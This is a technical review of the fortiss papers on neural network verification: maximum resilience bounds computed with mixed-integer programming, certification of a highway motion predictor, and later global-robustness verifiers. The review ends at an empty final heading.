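# The fortiss papers on neural network verification by Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess

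## What did the fortiss researchers want to prove about neural networks, and why?

Neural network verification means proving how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing is weaker because it covers only a sample of inputs and gives no certainty about the rest. A verifier, if it finishes, either proves that the network follows a stated rule on the whole set or finds an input on which it breaks the rule. In 2017 and 2018, a group at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, published two verification methods and a short paper on why certifying safety-critical software would need such methods.

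fortiss is the Bavarian state's research institute for software-intensive systems. ITEA, a European research programme for software, dates its founding to 2009, as a spin-off associated with the Technical University of Munich. The Free State of Bavaria holds most of the shares and the Fraunhofer society the rest, according to Bayern Innovativ's profile *Fortiss*. Chih-Hong Cheng, a principal scientist there, worked on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving hardware and software correct. He later led a sub-team on ISO PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles, as Automotive IQ's speaker page *Chih-Hong Cheng* records. Harald Ruess, scientific managing director of the institute, received the CAV award for earlier work on a family of solvers that much of this field uses (fortiss' *Dr. Harald Rueß receives internationally-renowned CAV award* tells the story). Georg Nührenberg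 is the third name on all the papers.

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) measured how much input disturbance a classifier tolerates. The researchers released it as a preprint in April 2017 and presented it that October in Pune at ATVA, a verification conference. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) followed in September. It set out the certification problem and applied the researchers' ideas to a network that predicts motion on a highway. A two-page version appeared at the DATE conference in Dresden in March 2018. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) dealt with binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights and activations take only the values +1 and -1. Its first version came out on 9 October 2017, and the paper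 appeared at the VSTTE conference in Oxford in July 2018.

The papers all use examples from driving. The resilience paper opens with self-driving cars, which might receive noisy or maliciously manipulated sensor data. The certification paper uses a highway predictor, and the BNN paper uses German traffic signs.

### Why ordinary certification breaks down

Safety standards for conventional software rely on traceability and test coverage. Traceability means that an assessor can follow each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Coverage means that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. A common criterion for the most critical software is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in every branching decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

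Cheng and colleagues argued in the certification paper that neither practice carries over to neural networks. Each neuron in a network multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights set in training, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, so an assessor has nothing to trace.

The problem with MC/DC depends on the network's activation function. Code that computes the arctangent as a plain formula contains no if-then branch, so any single test satisfies MC/DC for the entire network. The ReLU, max(0, x), is very common in modern networks. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, which creates a branch in every neuron. A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons, and the paper concludes that coverage is intractable.

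The argument about ReLU networks is a little imprecise. Strictly, MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition has its own effect, not to cover every combination of branches, so the number of tests required grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. It can still be hard to find an input that makes a neuron deep in the network active or inactive as required. The argument about arctangent networks is sound, because if a single arbitrary test can achieve full coverage, the coverage score doesn't measure anything an assessor should care about.

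The paper proposed three changes to certification practice:

- Engineers should link individual neurons to features of the input, to recover some of what traceability gave them.
- Formal analysis should replace coverage testing as the evidence that the network is correct.
- Engineers should validate the training data as part of the specification, since a network learns its behaviour from data. Recordings of drivers who pull into an occupied lane are, in effect, a bad requirement.

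Only the second of these is a matter of proof, and the resilience and BNN papers address it. For the highway predictor, the researchers wanted to prove that the network can never output a suggestion to move to the right lane while another vehicle is on the car's right.

### What a verifier decides

An engineer poses a problem to a verifier by specifying a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) calls these the precondition and postcondition. In its example, the precondition is that a vehicle is near an obstacle, and the outcome to exclude is the action that would make it collide.

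*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network as a running example. One input x feeds two ReLU neurons, with weights 1 and -1, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, or ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x). Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between -1 and 1. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it returns zero), so there are four cases.

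| Active neurons | Possible x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 to 1 | x |
| Second only | -1 to 0 | x |
| Both | 0 | 2x, so 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In each case the network is a linear formula, and its output cannot exceed 1. Four small calculations are therefore enough to prove this bound for infinitely many inputs. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 0.5, the first row would have given a counterexample, such as x = 0.8.

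A complete verifier always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. In practice, researchers hope that a solver can discard most of the cases without checking them one by one.

The fortiss group used existing solvers for this search. For ReLU networks they used mixed-integer programming. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints; a mixed-integer program (MIP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is active, so one MIP can cover all 2ⁿ cases. For binarized networks, where every signal has only two values, they used a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values that make a Boolean formula true or proves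 that none exist. SMT solvers, the kind Ruess helped to develop, combine a SAT solver with procedures for other mathematics, such as arithmetic on real numbers.

### Which properties are worth proving

It is not obvious how an engineer should specify the correct behavior of an image classifier, because nobody has a formula for what makes an image a picture of a car. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) name this lack of a specification as the main difficulty. The usual substitute is robustness, which means that a small change to the input, called a perturbation, should not change the class.

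A classifier produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In the resilience paper's example, scores of -1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72, so the classifier predicts the third class.

A network is locally robust at a given input if no perturbation up to a stated size changes the input's class. Katz and colleagues checked this at five points for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. For one of these points, they proved that changing each input value by up to 0.025 never altered the advice, but when they allowed changes of up to 0.05, the verifier found one that did. Such a proof covers only inputs near that point, and most images from a car's camera will be ones that nobody has checked.

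Global robustness is meant to cover all inputs at once. No useful classifier satisfies it literally, because an input on the border between two classes, such as an image between a 3 and a 5, can change class at the slightest perturbation. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing scores instead of classes. They encoded two copies of the network together and required that close inputs produce close outputs. The fortiss researchers still compared classes, but only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

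Neither version guarantees correctness, since a network that labels every image a 3 is perfectly robust. But when inputs and outputs have a plain meaning, such as the positions of nearby cars and a proposed lane change, an engineer can state a safety rule. Nührenberg (2017) presented both aims in *Challenges and state-of-the-art of neural network verification*, a talk at the European Space Agency that November: measuring resilience to disturbed input, and verifying safety properties where the inputs and outputs are interpretable.

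### The field in 2017, and what fortiss claimed to add

Verification tools had only just begun to handle networks of practical use. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, reports that earlier case studies had stopped at 6 nodes in one instance and 26 in another. Reluplex, the tool of Katz and colleagues, adapted the standard algorithm for linear programs so that ReLU constraints could be temporarily violated and then repaired, splitting into cases only when repair kept failing. They applied it to 45 prototype aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, and researchers still build on it, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). Ehlers combined a SAT solver with a linear approximation of the whole network; his digit recogniser had 1,341 nodes, but only 18 were ReLUs. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU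 neural networks*, used MIP to check whether a network can ever produce a given output, and found a fault in a pole-balancing controller in under a second. Huang and colleagues worked on much larger networks, image classifiers including one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, by searching a finite grid of changes around a single image. Katz and colleagues objected that such a guarantee holds only if the grid faithfully represents the continuous region. Most of the other case studies had a couple of hundred neurons, as the BNN paper says.

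The evidence for choosing MIP was mixed. When Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, it answered three within about a second and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split cases. Lomuscio and Maganti reported much better results with the same solver, which took 40 seconds on a problem with 526 yes/no variables. But it only had to find an input already known to exist, with all but 50 of the network's 1,000 inputs fixed, which is much easier than proving that no such input exists. Ehlers's experiments probably explain the disagreement best. Gurobi was too slow on his collision-avoidance network until he added his linear approximation to the problem, after which it was slightly faster than his own tool in most cases. So MIP could work if someone first narrowed the range of values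 each neuron could take, and much of the resilience paper is about how to do that.

Cheng and colleagues said the method in their resilience paper was new in two main ways. Earlier verifiers checked whether a network could tolerate a perturbation size that the user supplied, whereas theirs would find the largest tolerable size by solving an optimisation problem. That size would also apply to the network as a whole rather than to a single image.

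The second claim matters more for the researchers' purpose. They wanted the bound to serve as a contract between two engineering teams. The sensor designers would keep the total error below the bound, and the network designers could rely on their doing so. A bound for one image would be no use here, because the sensor team cannot know which images the network will receive.

Both claims are somewhat overstated. Katz and colleagues had already pointed out that a binary search using yes/no queries can approximate the best bound for a given input to any desired precision. The fortiss researchers accepted that this might work for their problem too, and questioned only how well it would scale. Katz and colleagues had also defined a global property and proved it, though only on small networks, because the proof uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and must cover the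 whole input domain. The fortiss researchers' remaining contribution was to combine the two aims by seeking an exact optimum over every input that a softmax classifier assigns to a class with enough confidence. Their method also doubles the number of ReLUs, because it needs one copy of the network for the original input and another for the disturbed input.

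## How is maximum resilience defined and computed?

Cheng and colleagues' definition of the maximum perturbation bound, Φ_m, specifies how to add up errors and which inputs the guarantee covers. The sensor team and the network team must agree on both points to make a contract.

A perturbation adds a number ε_i to each component a_i of the input. Its size is the sum of the absolute values, |ε₁| + ... + |ε_d|, known as the 1-norm. An error of 0.3 on one pixel therefore counts as much as errors of 0.1 on three pixels. The engineer then chooses two parameters:

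- The confidence ratio α, which is at least 1, selects the inputs. An input is confident for class m if the network makes m at least α times as probable as each other class.
- The whole number k sets the standard for failure. A perturbed input fails if at least k other classes are now as probable as m, or more so.

Φ_m is the largest number such that no confident input of class m fails under a perturbation smaller than Φ_m. In symbols, with p_j(a) for the probability of class j on input a:

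> If p_m(a) ≥ α · p_j(a) for every j ≠ m, and |ε₁| + ... + |ε_d| < Φ_m, then p_m(a + ε) ≤ p_j(a + ε) for at most k - 1 classes j ≠ m.

(The published definition also lets j equal m in the last count, which must be a slip, since m always ties with itself.) The bound for the whole network is the smallest Φ_m over all classes.

Class m must remain strictly the most probable when k = 1, but only has to stay in the top two when k = 2, so the prediction may change. The researchers used k = 2 in their experiments, which is an odd choice for a safety contract, because a network could start classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign and still pass if "stop sign" came second.

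### A small example

The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores, because the sum in their denominators cancels. Class m is therefore at least α times as probable as class j exactly when m's score exceeds j's by at least ln α. In the earlier example, the class with score 3 is e, or about 2.718, times as probable as the class with score 2.

In a small example, a network has two inputs, a₁ and a₂, both between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU neuron h = max(0, a₁ - a₂). The first class has score h, the second always has score 0.25, and k = 1. An input is confident for the first class if a₁ - a₂ is at least 0.25 + ln α, and it fails once a perturbation lowers a₁ - a₂ to 0.25. A total perturbation of t can change the difference by at most t, so making the closest confident input fail takes a total perturbation of ln α. Hence Φ for the first class is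 ln α, which is about 0.41 for α = 1.5.

The difference a₁ - a₂ can't exceed 1, so the first class has no confident inputs once ln α exceeds 0.75 (α above about 2.12). The optimisation problem is then infeasible, and any bound would be vacuously true.

At the other extreme, α = 1 gives a bound of zero. The input (0.25, 0) gives both classes a score of 0.25, so it counts as confident but already fails without perturbation. Raising α removes such ties. Raising k also helps, because with k = 2 the bound drops to zero only if three classes tie.

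Cheng and colleagues remark that α = 25 already restricts the analysis to inputs for which m's probability is above 0.95, which is true for two classes but not for the ten digits in their running example. If each of the other n - 1 classes has at most 1/α of m's probability, then m's own probability is at least α/(α + n - 1). For α = 25, that is 0.96 with two classes and about 0.74 with ten. Guaranteeing 0.95 with ten classes would take α = 171. Setting α to 25 can also exclude inputs that an engineer would want to keep. If m has probability 0.95 and one other class has the remaining 0.05, the ratio is only 19. To cover every input for which m's probability is at least 0.95, the engineer should set α to 19, which also admits some less certain inputs.

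### Writing the problem as a mixed-integer program

Computing Φ_m means finding the smallest perturbation that makes some confident input fail. The solver chooses the input and the perturbation together, so the program needs two copies of the network.

Within each copy, a neuron's weighted sum s is linear, but its output x = max(0, s) is not. The big-M encoding replaces this equation with six linear constraints. They use a 0/1 variable b, which indicates whether the neuron is active, and a constant M that neither x nor the absolute value of s can exceed.

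| Constraint | If b = 1 | If b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ s | x ≥ s | x ≥ s |
| s - bM ≤ 0 | s ≤ M | s ≤ 0 |
| s + (1 - b)M ≥ 0 | s ≥ 0 | s ≥ -M |
| x ≤ s + (1 - b)M | x ≤ s | x ≤ s + M |
| x ≤ bM | x ≤ M | x ≤ 0 |

When b is 1, the constraints force x = s and allow only sums of at least zero. When b is 0, they force x = 0 and allow only sums of at most zero. (The third and fourth constraints follow from the other four, so four would be enough.)

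Three parts of the definition still need linear form:

- **Confidence.** The program leaves out the softmax layer and requires m's score on the original input to exceed every other score by at least ln α. Cheng and colleagues prove this step as their Proposition 2, and it involves no approximation.
- **The size of the perturbation.** Each |ε_i| becomes a new variable e_i, with e_i ≥ ε_i and e_i ≥ -ε_i. The solver minimises the sum of the e_i, which pushes each one down to |ε_i|.
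- **Failure.** Each rival class j gets a 0/1 variable c_j, and at least k of these must equal 1. The constraint score_j ≥ score_m - M(1 - c_j), applied to the perturbed input, makes every chosen rival tie with m or beat it. For the other rivals, M makes the constraint harmless.

For the small example with ln α = 0.5, the program minimises e₁ + e₂ subject to h ≥ 0.75 in the first copy and h ≤ 0.25 in the second. One optimal solution starts at (1, 0.25) and lowers a₁ from 1 to 0.5, a perturbation of 0.5. The solver always returns an original input and its perturbed version along with the bound, and the researchers suggest adding the perturbed inputs to the training data.

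The encoding also handles max-pooling, where a neuron passes on the largest of its inputs. Arctangent neurons are harder to encode, so the researchers approximate the curve with a quadratic formula, which has an error below 0.0038, and let the neuron's output vary within that error. This allows behaviour that the real network doesn't have, so the computed minimum can be too low but never too high. A minimum that is too low is safe for the sensor team, but stricter than necessary. The approximation also means the method is no longer a complete verifier, because the failure it finds may not be real.

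### Why M has to be small

Any sufficiently large M gives the correct optimum, but a needlessly large one slows the search. A MIP solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, rather than only 0 or 1. The resulting linear program gives a lower bound on the optimum, and the solver then splits into the cases b = 0 and b = 1 to raise that bound. The solver needs more splits if the first bound is poor.

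If a neuron's weighted sum is 0, its true output is also 0. The last two constraints in the table then become x ≤ (1 - b)M and x ≤ bM. At b = 0.5, both allow x to be as large as M/2, which is 5,000 with the M = 10,000 used in the researchers' naive baseline.

The effect appears in the small example, where the true answer for ln α = 0.5 is 0.5. With M = 10,000, the relaxed program has a solution with no perturbation, because h can be 0.75 in the first copy and 0 in the second on the same input. The lower bound is therefore 0, which is useless. With M = 1, the relaxed output can be at most (s + 1)/2, so a₁ - a₂ must be at least 0.5 in the first copy. It must be at most 0.25 in the second, so the lower bound rises to 0.25.

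Cheng and colleagues compute M with interval arithmetic, working forward through the layers from the known range of each input. For each neuron, they multiply every incoming range by its weight, then add the lower ends and the upper ends separately. In the example, a₁ contributes the range 0 to 1 and -a₂ contributes -1 to 0, so the sum lies between -1 and 1, and M = 1 is enough. If the range of a neuron's sum lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is always active or always inactive and needs no 0/1 variable.

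Interval arithmetic takes little compute, but its bounds are loose because it treats neurons in the same layer as independent. If the example had a second neuron, max(0, a₂ - a₁), interval arithmetic would give an upper bound of 2 for the sum of the two outputs. The true maximum is 1, because at most one of them can be positive. Such errors accumulate in deeper networks, and the researchers reduced them by solving small MIPs that cover a few layers at a time.

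### What the bound is worth to an engineer

For k = 1, the contract between the two teams works even though the definition starts from the undisturbed input, which nobody sees on the road. Removing a perturbation is itself a perturbation of the same size, so if the network is confident about the disturbed image it receives, it would have given the undisturbed image the same class.

A bound in the 1-norm allows little noise from sensors that disturb every pixel. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess use digit images with 576 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 allows a single pixel to change almost from black to white, but if the error is spread evenly over all the pixels, each can be off by less than 0.0018. They note that other norms could be used instead.

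They also propose the bound as an objective way to compare networks, but for a fixed α it depends on the scale of each network's scores. Doubling both scores in the small example, to 2h and 0.5, leaves every input's class unchanged but lowers the bound from ln α to (ln α)/2, because more inputs near the border now count as confident. Halving the scores would double the bound. A network can therefore look more resilient just because its confidence is lower, and a comparison at a fixed α means little unless the networks express confidence on the same scale.

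Another objection is that "all inputs" includes images that no camera would produce. If the network classifies some pattern of noise as a 5 with high confidence, that pattern can determine Φ for the whole class. The guarantee still holds for real images, but it may be far too pessimistic. Excluding noise would require a formal description of meaningful images, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that such a description generally doesn't exist.

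Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not generally cover rotation or scaling. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixels a lot, so the perturbation is huge in the 1-norm even though a person would barely notice it.

### Later work on global robustness with confidence

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, credit the fortiss researchers with formulating global robustness for classification as a mixed-integer program. Wang, Huang and Zhu's own method bounds how much a network's output can change, not whether its class changes. It uses two copies of the network, links each neuron to its twin in the other copy, and computes an over-approximation. It handled networks with more than 5,000 neurons in under five hours, while exact methods failed to finish within a day on a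 network with 64 neurons.

They also tested something close to the fortiss contract on a simulated car that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. They proved that a pixel error of up to 2/255 shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding the network's ordinary error of 0.0730 gave 0.1298, below the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate. This total is not a proven limit, because the 0.0730 is only the worst error on a dataset.

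VHAGaR, a verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, comes closest to the fortiss question. It measures confidence as the gap δ between the top score and the next one. Given a fixed range of perturbations, it computes the smallest δ above which no input changes class. Cheng and colleagues instead fix the confidence and look for the smallest harmful perturbation. For k = 1 and the same norm, both methods describe the same relation between confidence and perturbation size, with δ = ln α. In the small example, fixing ln α at 0.3 gives a harmful perturbation of 0.3, and allowing perturbations of up to 0.3 makes every confidence above 0.3 safe. The fortiss version suits an engineer who still has to choose a sensor, while VHAGaR is more useful once the sensor's inaccuracy is known.

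Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call their property "the first to consider the classifier's minimal bound satisfying global robustness". This is fair if taken literally, since the fortiss researchers never minimised the confidence. But they also write that no earlier work gives a precise guarantee about when a classifier keeps its class, and the 2017 bound with k = 1 gives one. Their preprint does not cite the fortiss paper, although it cites a paper by Wang and colleagues that describes it.

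Like the fortiss method, VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as a MIP. It adds two things:

- It looks for relations between the copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that doesn't read that pixel has the same value in both copies, and one 0/1 variable can serve for both.
- It runs an attack that searches for confident inputs that a perturbation can still fool, which gives the solver a good starting point.

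The VHAGaR paper compares the tool with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons with a three-hour limit. The gap between the proven lower and upper bounds, as a percentage of the highest confidence the network can reach, averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. The comparison somewhat favors VHAGaR, because Marabou answers yes/no questions and had to be wrapped in a binary search, and its upper bounds were all above 100%, where they carry no information. VHAGaR also ran 78.6 times faster than its own MIP without the two additions. This comparison is more informative because that variant is the most like the fortiss encoding.

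VHAGaR covers rotation, one fixed angle at a time, and its results show how much the objection about noise matters. For one digit classifier and a rotation of 10 degrees, it guaranteed that the class would not change only when the classifier's confidence was above about 80% of the maximum. No image in the dataset got above 30%, so the guarantee covered none of them. Among those images, the highest confidence at which the rotation still changed the class was about 11%. Most of the gap between 11% and 80% must come from inputs unlike anything in the dataset.

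In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues cite the fortiss paper only in a list of mixed-integer techniques. They present their method as the first automated one for confidence-based properties that relate two runs of a network, and as the first to support softmax. Both claims need qualifying, because the fortiss bound relates two runs and handles softmax exactly. They added a threshold on the probability itself and a fairness property. The threshold is easier to interpret than a ratio, but it requires approximating softmax. The resulting error in the confidence is at most about 0.17 for three classes, and their formula gives a bound of 0.5 for ten. They tested networks of up to 50 neurons and took 45 seconds to find that a credit-risk model was robust above a confidence of 0.75.

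They also warn that a network can count as safe merely because its confidence never reaches the threshold. This happened in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), where the researchers searched for the lowest safe threshold of networks trained on census data. When they allowed four or five flips in each binarized numerical feature, no valid input reached the threshold they found.

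Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the one-sided definition too strict, since even networks that seem secure can violate it. Both it and the fortiss definition count a change of class as a failure even if the network has low confidence in the new class. They count only changes from one confident classification to another, arguing that a person can review the doubtful cases. In the small example with ln α = 0.2, this doubles the bound from 0.2 to 0.4, because the perturbation has to carry the input to the border and then equally far beyond it. Their tool, TwoSafe, encloses the possible values of both runs, and of the difference between them, in simple geometric shapes. It handled networks with 500 ReLUs in one layer or six layers of 50, compared with 15 ReLUs for the 2024 method.

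## How large a network could the resilience method handle, and what did later work change?

Cheng and colleagues computed an exact Φ_m for networks with up to 70 hidden neurons. On easier questions, such as whether a single image tolerates a given disturbance, their method usually worked on networks with 200. Later verifiers have handled a network with more than 100,000, but only on the easier kind of question.

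### How the researchers sped up the search

Interval arithmetic gave the solver a first value of M for each neuron. Cheng and colleagues then added three heuristics.

They tightened these values with the small MIPs described earlier. Each MIP models only part of the network, such as the two layers before a neuron, and finds the largest value that neuron can take. The MIPs for different neurons are independent, so they can run in parallel.

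They also made the solver branch on early layers first. Deciding whether a first-layer neuron is active affects every layer after it, so an early decision narrows the search more than a late one.

Finally, they gave the solver a starting solution. They found an arbitrary confident input, then computed the smallest perturbation that makes it fail, which is much easier because the original input is now a constant. The earlier example had the single neuron max(0, a₁ - a₂), a rival score of 0.25 and ln α = 0.5. If the sampled input is (1, 0), the difference must fall from 1 to 0.25, a perturbation of 0.75. The solver can then discard every branch whose lower bound is at least 0.75 while it looks for the true minimum of 0.5. The researchers also suggested requiring the plain sum of the ε_i to lie between -0.75 and 0.75, but this adds little, because positive and negative errors cancel.

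A MIP solver's branches are separate subproblems, so processor cores can work on them in parallel. On a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, run times fell as the number of threads rose from 8 to 32, but 64 threads brought no further gain. Harder problems, including computing Φ_m, benefited from more threads.

### Run times for single images

To measure the effect of the heuristics, Cheng and colleagues asked whether a disturbance up to a given size δ can make one particular image fail. This needs only one copy of the network, since the original image is fixed. They used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran IBM's solver CPLEX on 12 threads with a limit of one hour. These are seven of their 20 checks on digit networks, with times in seconds:

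| Hidden neurons | δ | Result | M = 10,000 | M from interval arithmetic | Small MIPs, early layers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | Counterexample | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328.3 |
| 100 | 0.075 | Proof | 477.8 | 186.8 | 35.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | Proof | Time-out | Time-out | 2,015.9 |
| 200 | 0.025 | Proof | 464.7 | 489.4 | 38.1 |
| 200 | 0.025 | Proof | Time-out | Time-out | 54.3 |
| 200 | 0.05 | Counterexample | Time-out | 261.4 | 3,197.6 |
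| 200 | 0.05 | Unknown | Time-out | Time-out | Time-out |

The baseline with M = 10,000 left eight of the 20 checks unfinished. With interval arithmetic, only one of these finished, and four of the five longer proofs that the baseline had completed took more time. With the small MIPs and the branching rule, only two checks remained unfinished, and the time for four checks fell from over an hour to between 54 and 128 seconds.

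But all six counterexamples took longer to find than with interval arithmetic alone, one of them about a thousand times longer. This is probably because solving the small MIPs takes time whether or not a counterexample exists, while a search for one can stop at the first it finds, even if the bounds are loose. Running both encodings in parallel would have avoided most of the slowdown.

The researchers claim a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude over a plain MIP encoding. On the five longer proofs that the baseline finished, the speed-up was only a factor of 4 to 14. The claim therefore depends on the proofs where the baseline timed out, which give only a minimum speed-up. In the best case, their method took 54 seconds and the baseline ran for more than an hour, a factor of at least 66. A hundredfold speed-up is plausible for the hardest proofs, but these results don't establish it.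 The runs also didn't include the sampled starting solution, so its benefit is unknown.

### Exact bounds for small networks

Computing Φ_m is much harder than checking one image, because the solver needs two copies of the network and must search over all confident inputs. Cheng and colleagues report nine exact values, none for MNIST.

Five of the values are for a simulated robot with 27 inputs and 15 hidden neurons, and each took at most 1.5 seconds. For one class, the bound rose from 0.15 at α = 1.1 to 1.27 at α = 1.7, since it takes a larger disturbance to confuse the network about an input it is more confident about. The other four are for networks with 70 hidden neurons that drive a car in a highway simulation:

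| Inputs | α | Φ_m | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 11.35 | 421.6 |
| 30 | 78.0 | 69.91 | 86.4 |
| 45 | 13.5 | 7.62 | 124.5 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 0.81 | 2,246.8 |

These four computations used 360-fold parallelisation, so the slowest may have taken up to 225 hours of processor time. The researchers also admit that scalability sometimes depends on a high α, which leaves fewer inputs to search. That makes the bound easier to compute but less useful to the sensor team. At α = 78, the bound does not cover an input for which the network gives the right class 50 times the probability of the next one.

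### A motion predictor for highways

The method could handle larger networks when the safety rule involved only one copy of the network. In their certification paper, Cheng and colleagues verified networks that predict how a car should move on a highway. The 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. The output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

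The safety rule was that the network must never suggest a large leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left. (The paper's abstract gives the equivalent rule for the right lane.) The researchers first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvres, then had the solver maximise the mean sideways velocity over all inputs with a vehicle on the left. They used a 12-core machine.

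| Hidden layers × neurons | Maximum velocity (m/s) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 549.1 |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28.2 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 645.9 |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 13,351.2 |
| 4 × 60 | Not found | Time-out |

For the largest network, with 240 hidden neurons, the solver could not find the maximum velocity, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. Proving a limit is easier because the solver can stop as soon as its upper bound drops below 3. The resilience paper had presented computing an optimum as an advance over checking a limit that the user supplies, and this result slightly weakens the case for it.

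Cheng and colleagues were surprised that networks trained on the same data did not all satisfy the rule. They don't state the velocity limit they applied, and every maximum in the table is below 3 m/s. With a limit of 1 m/s, the two smallest networks would pass and the next three would fail. Whatever the limit was, the maxima differ more than fourfold, which is a good reason to verify each trained network individually, even if the data and the training method have already been checked.

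Run time also depended on factors other than size, since the 4 × 25 network took a twentieth as long as the 4 × 20 network. The researchers concluded that scalability needed improvement and suggested low-precision weights as one way to achieve it, an idea they pursued in the BNN paper.

### Better bounds and a smaller input region

The main technical response was *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake at MIT. They kept the MIP approach but made it far faster for single images. They presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2019.

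Their most effective change was to replace the single constant M with separate lower and upper bounds. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum can lie anywhere between -1 and 10, so M has to be 10. When the sum is 0, the true output is also 0, but the relaxed program allows any output up to the smaller of 10(1 - b) and 10b, which reaches 5 at b = 0.5. With separate bounds, the limits become 1 - b and 10b, and the output can be at most 10/11, or about 0.91, at b = 1/11. Cheng and colleagues had already computed both ends of each neuron's range, but their encoding used whichever was larger in absolute value for both.

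The MIT researchers also computed the bounds only for inputs near the image being checked. In the example neuron max(0, a₁ - a₂), a₁ - a₂ ranges from -1 to 1 over all inputs, so the neuron needs a 0/1 variable. If each component of the input (0.9, 0.2) can change by at most 0.1, a₁ - a₂ stays between 0.5 and 0.9. The neuron is then always active and needs no 0/1 variable.

To save time on the bounds themselves, they start with interval arithmetic and turn to linear programming only for neurons whose sign remains unclear.

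They tested each change by removing it while keeping the other two, on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs:

| Version | Mean seconds per image |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 3.52 |
| Linear programming from the start | 7.77 |
| Bounds computed for all possible images | 57.96 |
| A single M | 4,598.15 |

(The third figure leaves out about an hour spent once on bounds that every image can reuse.)

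This was not a direct comparison with the fortiss method, whose code was not public. The version with a single M took 4,598 seconds, of which 4,465 went into computing bounds, mostly by linear programming, which Cheng and colleagues did not use for this purpose. The time for solving the main problem is more informative, and it rose from 0.08 seconds with separate bounds to 133 seconds with a single M.

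Tjeng and colleagues credit the fortiss paper with both interval arithmetic and the use of MIPs to bound single neurons, but they correct its claim that the small MIPs give correct bounds only if the solver finishes. A solver maximising a neuron's value always has a proven upper bound, which falls as the search proceeds. If the solver has found a value of 3 and shown that nothing exceeds 5, an engineer can stop it and safely use 5. Stopping early might have reduced the fixed overhead that made the easy checks so slow.

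### Why the number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty

The largest network in the MIT experiments had 107,496 units and classified small colour photographs. The verifier took 15 seconds per image on average and reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. It was this fast because about 105,600 of the units were provably always active or always inactive near a typical image, which left about 1,900 for the solver to consider.

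The network also misclassified 73% of ordinary test images. Its designers had trained it to be robust to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and such training tends to fix more neurons in one state. For example, two classifiers of digits had the same 4,804 ReLUs but different robust training. One had an average of 121 undecided neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

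Tjeng and colleagues' method found the smallest harmful change to an image 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper. They used Gurobi, the same solver that had timed out on most of the queries Katz and colleagues gave it. This supports the view that good bounds matter more for MIP than a special solver.

Little of this progress applies to Φ_m, because Φ_m is defined over every confident input rather than a small region around one image, where most neurons are fixed. The separate bounds would still help, but the solver would have to handle far more undecided neurons, in two copies of the network.

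### Where complete verification stands now

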